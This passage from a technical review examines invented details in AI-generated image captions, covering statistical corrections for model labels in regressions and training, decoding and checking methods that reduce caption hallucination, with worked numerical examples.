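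Researchers disagree about how much these corrections improve on analyzing the gold sample alone. Baumann and colleagues found that the corrections greatly reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between the two kinds of error. But Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used newer models on three text datasets and got smaller errors in the regression coefficients by combining model and human labels than by using the same number of human labels alone.

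Wang and Li also found that correction can increase error. On a dataset of protest events, the uncorrected labels gave smaller coefficient errors than the corrected ones, because the models' bias was smaller than the random error from a sample of 450 human labels. However, an analyst without such a sample cannot know whether the bias is small.

### Correction without a gold sample

Egami and Shin propose a method for cases where nobody can supply gold labels. It needs at least three imperfect labels for each item, which could come from three captioners describing the same photographs.

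The method first estimates each captioner's error rates from how often the captioners agree. Three captioners' yes-or-no answers about whether a dog is present can form eight patterns. The patterns' shares add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are how often a dog is actually present and the three captioners' sensitivities and false-positive rates. If the captioners' errors are independent and each captioner is more likely to mention a dog when one is there, the shares determine all seven unknowns.

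The second step applies the dog formula to individual labels:

M = (label − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

With the outdoor error rates, a caption that mentions a dog gets a value of 1.0625, and one that doesn't gets −0.1875. Since 23% of captions mention a dog, the average is 10%, as it should be. The method then combines the values from the three captioners as

M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

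and uses the result in the regression in place of the true label. This combination protects against small mistakes in the estimated rates. For a photograph with a dog, each M should average 1. If M₁ averages 1 + e because of such a mistake, the total is (1 + e) + (1 + e) + 1 − 2(1 + e), which is still 1.

Egami and Shin tested the method on 1,412 online complaints about Chinese officials, with labels from three language models. Expert labels gave a coefficient of −1.04, while labels from one model at a time gave estimates from −1.87 to −0.39. The new method gave −0.84 without any expert labels, and design-based supervised learning gave −1.28 with 500 expert labels. In repeated samples, the 95% intervals from the uncorrected models contained the expert result between 15% and 57% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it 86% of the time, which was clearly better but meant they were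 still too narrow. The figure for design-based supervised learning was 98%.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that captioners' errors are independent given each item's true label and recorded features, such as image quality or a text embedding. Captioners are likely to violate this assumption because they can share a language prior. Suppose 10% of outdoor photographs contain dogs, and a tenth of the rest show a leash or a ball on the grass. If each of three captioners is as likely to mention a dog in these dogless photographs as in photographs with dogs, the method cannot distinguish the two groups. It would count the dogless photographs, which are 9% of the total, as containing dogs and estimate the share with dogs at 19% instead of 10%.

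With four or more captioners, the analyst can test whether the pattern of agreement fits the assumption, but the test wouldn't detect the shared error in this example. Recording that the photographs show parks wouldn't help either, because the captioners would still share the error among photographs of parks. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families, varying the prompts and including people who can't see the models' answers. If the assumption remains doubtful, they recommend collecting some gold labels, which can also correct the method's remaining bias. Dell and Rambachan consider inference without a random gold sample a largely open problem.

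### When the variable is an embedding

The examples so far correct labels that a person can check, but nobody can look at a photograph and write down its correct embedding. This isn't a problem if a classifier only uses the caption's embedding to predict a label that a person can check, such as whether the photograph shows a dog. Prediction-powered inference compares the classifier's answer with a person's and doesn't depend on how the classifier reached its answer.

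If the embedding itself is the variable, the analyst needs a reference vector. One option is to have people remove the false statements from a random sample of captions and then embed the edited versions. Captions written from scratch would be worse references because they would also differ in style. The analyst could then apply the prediction-powered formula to each entry of the average embedding, because *PPI++* covers parameters with any number of dimensions. This would correct only for invented details. Correcting for omissions would require people to add the missing details too.

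Regression on a whole embedding is much harder to correct. An embedding with 768 entries has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances, and 400 edited captions are too few to estimate reliably how invented content changes all of them. Compressing the embedding to ten dimensions first would leave 55. Errors in several related predictors can also shift effects from one coefficient to another instead of simply weakening them all. If the entries that represent dogs are unreliable, part of the dogs' effect can appear in the coefficients for entries that represent parks.

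The standard guarantees don't cover some other analyses, such as the usual methods of clustering embeddings. Angelopoulos and colleagues' main theory covers quantities that solve a convex optimization problem, where any local minimum is also a global one. These include averages, quantiles and ordinary regression coefficients.

*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) comes closest to a method for correcting whole embeddings. It offers bias corrections for regressions on generated variables and suggests that they could reduce bias from errors in embeddings. According to Egami and Shin, however, its theory assumes that measurement errors shrink as the sample grows. Collecting more photographs would not shrink the errors of a captioner that invents dogs in 15% of outdoor photographs without dogs.

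Wang and Li keep a model's probabilities for all categories instead of only its top choice, a smaller change than replacing labels with embeddings. With a prediction-powered correction, this reduced coefficient errors by 3.4% to 20.8%. Without human labels, it helped in only five of nine comparisons. Each probability corresponds to a category that a person can check, which is rarely true of the numbers in an embedding.

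Analysts can often avoid the problem by turning a result from embeddings into a claim about something visible in the photographs. Suppose the embeddings of outdoor captions are closer to the embedding of "dog" than those of indoor captions are. People can check a random sample of the photographs for dogs, and the analyst can use their findings to correct the estimated shares of outdoor and indoor photographs that contain dogs.

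## Reducing invented content in captions

Statistical correction can repair an estimate, but the invented details stay in the captions and will still turn up in searches. Developers can train a captioner to invent less, and people who run one can change how it selects words. Anyone with the images can check the finished captions against them, and someone who controls only the prompt can also help by changing it.

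### Training on pairs of captions

Zhang and colleagues built the captioner behind the Hunyuan dataset from an open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. GPT-4o wrote captions with many names and facts, people corrected the obvious errors, and the team fine-tuned the model on the 43,408 captions they kept. The fine-tuned model then wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images. A critic made of two 72-billion-parameter models split each caption into visual details and checked whether each detail was true of the image. The team then paired the best and worst captions of an image.

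Long captions are more likely to contain an error, so a model could learn from such pairs simply to write less. To prevent this, the team selected 218,000 pairs in which the preferred and rejected captions had similar average lengths. They trained the model on these by direct preference optimization (DPO). For an image x with preferred caption y₊ and rejected caption y₋, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) ÷ π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) ÷ π₀(y₋|x)] ).

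Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a caption, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a reference model, a frozen copy of the same model from the start of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a change in probability affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the clean caption and halves that of the faulty one, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1.

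The improvement leveled off as the team added pairs, and they attribute this plateau to the fixed reference. They therefore made the improved model the new reference, had it caption another 200,000 images, and trained it on 139,000 new pairs. They call this continuous DPO. On held-out images, GPT-4o judged 48.3% of the original model's captions to be free of invented details, compared with 77.9% of the final model's. The continuous step accounts for only 3.4 points of the rise. The share of captions with at most two invented details rose from 87.9% to about 98%.

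Zhang and colleagues also trained new vision-language models on 20 million pairs from each of several sources.

| Training text | Average on 15 tasks | Average on 20 recognition domains |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | 53.12 | 36.33 |
| Captions from the original Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.31 | 39.97 |
| Captions from the improved captioner | 59.35 | 43.80 |

The paper's main reported gain over alt-text is 6.2 points on 15 tasks, but captions from the original model already gain 5.2 points. One of the 15 tasks measures the share of the new model's captions that are clean. Without that task, the new model's captions lead the original model's by about half a point.

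Even this small lead may come from the names and facts the captioner learned in the first stage of training, rather than from fewer inventions. The larger lead in recognizing landmarks, plants and similar things fits that explanation. Training another model on captions produced by the captioner after fine-tuning but before DPO would help separate the two effects.

### Rewarding completeness as well as accuracy

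A reward that counts only errors can lead a captioner to leave out objects that are in the image, as Nguyen and colleagues found in their 2026 work on metric-driven training. They kept the captioner InstructBLIP fixed and trained only 20 vectors placed before the instruction. Each finished caption received a reward, and a penalty at every token kept the wording close to the original model's. When the reward was based on CHAIRᵢ alone, the share of an image's objects that captions mentioned fell from 71.3% to 20.6%.

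When the reward was the F1 score of object precision and recall, captions still mentioned 70.2% of the objects. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, and the average caption length fell from 110 tokens to 81. Training took about a day on eight graphics processors. The main results used COCO's object labels, but the share still fell to 22.3% with labels from an automatic detector. Neither reward covers colors or relations, so the shorter captions may have lost true details that the recall score doesn't measure.

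Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, reward a broader range of content. Four models wrote questions about 44,000 images, roughly ten for each. The completeness reward is the share of those questions that a judge model can answer correctly from the caption. For the correctness reward, a program splits the caption into short statements, and a judge scores each against the image from 0 to 1. The total is

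R = α × completeness + (1 − α) × correctness.

The captioner writes five captions per image, and training makes the captions that score above the average of the five more likely. The table gives results for charts and for images with text. "Answered" is the share of questions answered correctly from captions, and "correct" is the average correctness score.

| Reward | Charts, answered | Charts, correct | Text, answered | Text, correct |
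|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone lowered completeness by almost ten points on images with text, while rewarding both correctness and completeness improved all four scores. Across all the test sets, however, completeness rose from 50.05 to 52.80 and correctness only from 70.19 to 70.57. The small gain in correctness is surprising because the paper sets α to 0.05, which by its formula gives correctness 95% of the weight. The choice of judge may be part of the reason. Correctness was judged by Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model that Tang and colleagues were training, so the judge probably missed many of the captioner's errors.

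*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) uses an image generator to make better preference pairs for DPO. The captioner describes a photograph several times, and the generator draws a picture from each description. A judge model lists objects that appear both in the photograph and repeatedly in the generated pictures. The captioner then writes new captions using this list as a guide, and the judge picks the most and least faithful. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.9% to 1.8% on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark. The main comparison omits how many real objects the captions mention, so some of the drop could come from more cautious captions.

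The results of DPO depend heavily on the choice of preference pairs. *BTS* also tried DPO with LLaVA-1.5-7B, using answers the model generated without the image as the rejected examples. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 51.4% to 49.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How contrastive decoding works

Contrastive decoding leaves the captioner's parameters alone and changes how it selects each word. At every step, the program runs the captioner twice, once normally and once without a proper view of the image, and uses the second result to correct the first. The degraded run may receive no image, a noisy one or only the least useful parts of it. If the program removes the image, the corrected score of a token is

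log p(yᵢ | V, T, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) + α c(yᵢ),

where c is the log-ratio defined earlier, which measures how much the image raises the token's probability, and α sets the strength of the correction. The program usually considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, which keeps it from choosing something absurd.

In the earlier example, the captioner gave "fork" a probability of 0.45 and "napkin" 0.40, although the photograph showed a napkin and no fork. With α at 1, "fork" scores −0.80 − 0.29, or −1.09, and "napkin" scores −0.92 + 1.39, or 0.47, so the captioner writes "napkin", as it would with any α above about 0.07.

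The same correction can introduce an error if the captioner misreads the image. Suppose a coat on a chair looks somewhat like a man, and the image raises the probability of "man" from 0.10 to 0.40 and of "coat" from 0.30 to 0.45. An ordinary captioner correctly writes "coat". With α at 1, "man" scores 0.47 and "coat" scores −0.39, so the contrastive captioner wrongly writes "man". The method can remove inventions that come from the language prior, but it strengthens any word the image makes more likely, whether or not that word is correct.

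### Conflicting results for contrastive decoding

*BTS* reported that contrastive decoding did not reduce invention in free captions. It tested several versions on 500 COCO photographs against greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token. One version removed the image at every step. A gated version applied the correction only when the image had made the chosen content word less likely, and a third used a noisy image. None lowered either CHAIR score. Removing the image significantly raised CHAIRᵢ, from 25.7% to 28.2% without the gate and to 27.7% with it.

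Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, report large gains from a more elaborate method. They argue that the image matters less as a caption grows, because the text already written carries much of the visual information. Removing the image then changes little, so contrasting the outputs with and without it becomes ineffective. CRoPS therefore uses two degraded runs. One keeps all the text but only the least important parts of the image. The other drops the image and the most important words, and is given more weight as the caption grows.

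*Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2025) compares its own technique with two contrastive methods. All the results in the table are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photographs. Each cell gives the value before and after the change.

| Study and method | CHAIRₛ | Recall | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BTS*, image removed | 51.4 → 54.8% | 79.1 → 78.8% | 84 → 70 |
| *BTS*, noisy image | 51.4 → 52.6% | 79.1 → 78.4% | 84 → 83 |
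| Anand and colleagues, noisy image | 57.0 → 53.3% | 75.0 → 77.9% | – |
| Anand and colleagues, altered instruction | 57.0 → 52.5% | 75.0 → 77.7% | – |
| Anand and colleagues, image removed | 57.0 → 47.1% | 75.0 → 74.8% | – |
| Anand and colleagues, CRoPS | 57.0 → 39.5% | 75.0 → 76.3% | – |
| Shi and colleagues, noisy image | 53.0 → 48.7% | 81.0 → 77.3% | 92 → 100 |
| Shi and colleagues, altered instruction | 53.0 → 56.2% | Unclear | 92 → 103 |

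Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Anand and colleagues compared the methods with sampling, which selects tokens partly at random and so makes more errors. In their tests, beam search, which keeps several probable captions in play without randomness, reached 50.7% without any contrast, better than the noisy-image method's 53.3%. CRoPS still beat beam search by 11 points, so the baseline doesn't account for its result, but a direct comparison with greedy decoding would be more convincing.

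The studies also used different settings. *BTS* chose an α of 3 for its image-removed versions because that value worked best on yes-or-no questions, then used it for captions. A weaker correction might have done less damage. The captions with more invented content were shorter, so length doesn't explain the bad result. CHAIR values depend on how each team matches words to objects, so changes within a study are more informative than differences between studies.

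Results on a second benchmark, AMBER, are similarly inconsistent. The noisy-image method lowered the share of invented objects from 10.6% to 9.0% in Anand and colleagues' tests but raised it from 7.9% to 8.1% in Nam and Jeong's. Some apparent improvements come from captions that mention fewer objects. A related method called ClearSight, which adjusts the model's attention to the image, reduced Qwen2-VL's CHAIRₛ from 33.2% to 13.5%, but recall fell from 68.1% to 38.2%.

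Simple contrastive decoding is not a dependable way to clean up captions. CRoPS is more promising, but it reduced hallucination less on newer models (from 37.4% to 33.2% on LLaVA-NeXT and from 33.2% to 26.9% on Qwen2-VL) and took about three times as long as ordinary sampling. Any such method needs the model's probabilities at every step, which a commercial interface may not provide in full.

### Checking the finished caption

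Object detectors provide an independent check on what an image contains. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images*, have GPT-4o list the objects in a caption and suggest others that often occur with them. Three detectors then look for all of these objects in the image. GPT-4o removes from the caption any object that none of the detectors finds. If the detectors find an object missing from the caption with enough confidence, the captioner describes that part of the image, and GPT-4o adds the description to the caption.

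Lee and colleagues tested the corrected captions on 266 crowded, high-resolution photographs by having GPT-4o answer questions about which objects were present, using only the captions. When the absent objects in the questions were chosen at random, correcting InstructBLIP's captions raised precision from 44.7% to 55.5% and recall from 8.9% to 13.4%. But across three captioners and three sets of questions, accuracy with the corrected captions was only 50.7% to 51.5%, about the same as always answering no.

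The rewriting can also add errors. In one printed example, the original caption describes a car as a vintage model, and the corrected one identifies it as a Fiat Abarth 1300 GT, but it is a Fiat 124 Coupe. The detectors can confirm that there is a car but not its model, and GPT-4o rewrites the caption without seeing the photograph. Deleting unsupported phrases without inserting new ones would avoid this problem.

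Question-answering checks can cover more than objects. A program splits the caption into statements and asks a vision-language model whether each is true of the image. Zhang and Tang and their colleagues use critics that do this during training. But models are poor at spotting errors in good captions, especially their own. Suppose 60 of 1,000 sentences are false, and a checker flags 60% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Deleting everything it flags lowers the error rate from 6% to 2.8%, but removes 94 true sentences along with 36 false ones.

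Shi and colleagues instead send the caption to an image generator. If the caption of the girl mentions a man on a couch, the generated picture will probably show one, and the difference from the photograph becomes visible. They use this difference to change the captioner's internal vectors, at the positions that represent the image:

K′ = K + αf(I) − βf(I′).

K is the original vector, and f(I) and f(I′) represent the photograph and the generated picture. The captioner then writes a new caption. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 53.0% to 47.8%, recall fell by less than a point and length hardly changed. The effect varied widely between models. With LLaVA-NeXT, the share fell from 22.4% to 6.6%, but captions became almost 30% shorter. With InstructBLIP, the share fell only from 57.4% to 56.4%.

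The method requires a generated picture and a second caption for every image. A difference between the pictures doesn't prove that the caption is wrong, because the generator fills in whatever the caption leaves out, such as the color of the table.

### Do cleaner captions give better results?

Most of these studies measure the captions or the captioner, and few measure what happens when someone uses the captions as data.

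| Method | Main evidence on captions | Evidence beyond caption quality |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous DPO | Share of clean captions | Models trained on the captions |
| Separate rewards for completeness and correctness | Share of true statements | Questions answered from the captions |
| Metric-driven training | CHAIR and recall | Embedding similarity to human captions |
| DPO with generated pictures | AMBER | Questions about images and tests of image embeddings |
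| Contrastive decoding | CHAIR and recall | Questions about images |
| Checks with object detectors | Ratings by a model | Questions answered from the captions |
| Editing with a generated picture | CHAIR and recall | Yes-or-no questions about images |

Having a model answer questions with the image available tests the model, not its captions. Tang and Lee and their colleagues had a model answer questions from captions, which is closer to how an analyst uses captions. Nam and Jeong report that their training improved the captioner's image encoder in a linear-probe test on ImageNet, but this result is about image embeddings, not caption embeddings.

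Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that text embeddings may respond little to cleaner captions. The team scored captions with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words in a generated caption with those in a human one. When the share of invented objects fell from 25.8% to 6.8%, BERTScore rose only from 85.8 to 86.9. When they also rewarded resemblance to human captions, it rose to 92.4, with the share of invented objects still at about 6.9%. Matching the human wording raised the score much more than removing most of the invented objects did. Whether embeddings move closer to a reference is therefore a poor test of a cleaning method.

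### Options for someone with a fixed captioner

Asking for shorter captions can greatly reduce invented objects on some models. When Nguyen and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for a short caption instead of a detailed description, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 60.9% to 3.1%. With mPLUG-Owl, it fell only from 71.4% to 60.6%. Short captions also omit more, so they suit questions about the main subject better than questions about small background objects.

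Warnings in the prompt help less. Instructions designed to prevent invention lowered InstructBLIP's share from 59.1% to 45.1%, but recall also fell from 71.3% to 63.1%. These tests measure caption quality, and the effect on a search or a regression depends on which details are lost.

Someone who only needs to know whether each photograph contains a dog can ask the model that directly. A yes-or-no answer distinguishes "there is no dog" from "the caption didn't mention one", and it gives every image a value that people can check. The answers can be less reliable when the object is absent but often appears with others in the picture. In the *BTS* tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered yes to about 12% of questions about such objects, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen absent objects. The prompt should also allow "cannot tell", because some photographs don't contain the answer.

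Using several captioners helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose three captioners each mention the man in 70% of kitchen photographs that show one, and invent a man in 8% of those that don't. If their errors are independent and we count a man only when at least two captions mention him, we detect the man in 78% of the photographs that show one and wrongly count a man in only 1.8% of the others. If all three invent a man in the same photographs, the false positive rate stays at 8%.

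Averaging the three captions' embeddings instead reduces the weight of a detail in only one caption to a third, whether the detail is true or false. Some evidence suggests that combining captions helps the final analysis. In the lifelog study, a pair of captioners scored slightly higher than the best single one, and in the brain study, averaging five human captions improved the predictions. Neither result shows that the gain came from removing invented details.

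Existing human text can supply facts that a captioner would otherwise omit or guess. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o its instructions in a useful order. It had to describe the image accurately, without subjective remarks such as "gives a sense of tranquility", before consulting the image's original title. It could use names from the title only if the image supported them, and it then had to explain its changes. GPT-4o still invented many details, so people had to review the captions. A title can also be wrong or describe something outside the frame, so it is safer to store the original text separately as well.

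Before applying any of these methods to a whole collection, an analyst should try it on a sample of images from each group in the comparison and have people count both invented and omitted details. A lower average error rate can hide a worse imbalance. Suppose a captioner wrongly mentions a man in 8% of kitchen captions and 1% of garden captions, and a checking model with similar biases removes a quarter of these errors from the kitchen captions and three quarters from the garden captions. The rates fall to 6% and 0.25%, but the error is now 24 times as common in kitchen captions as in garden captions, up from eight times.
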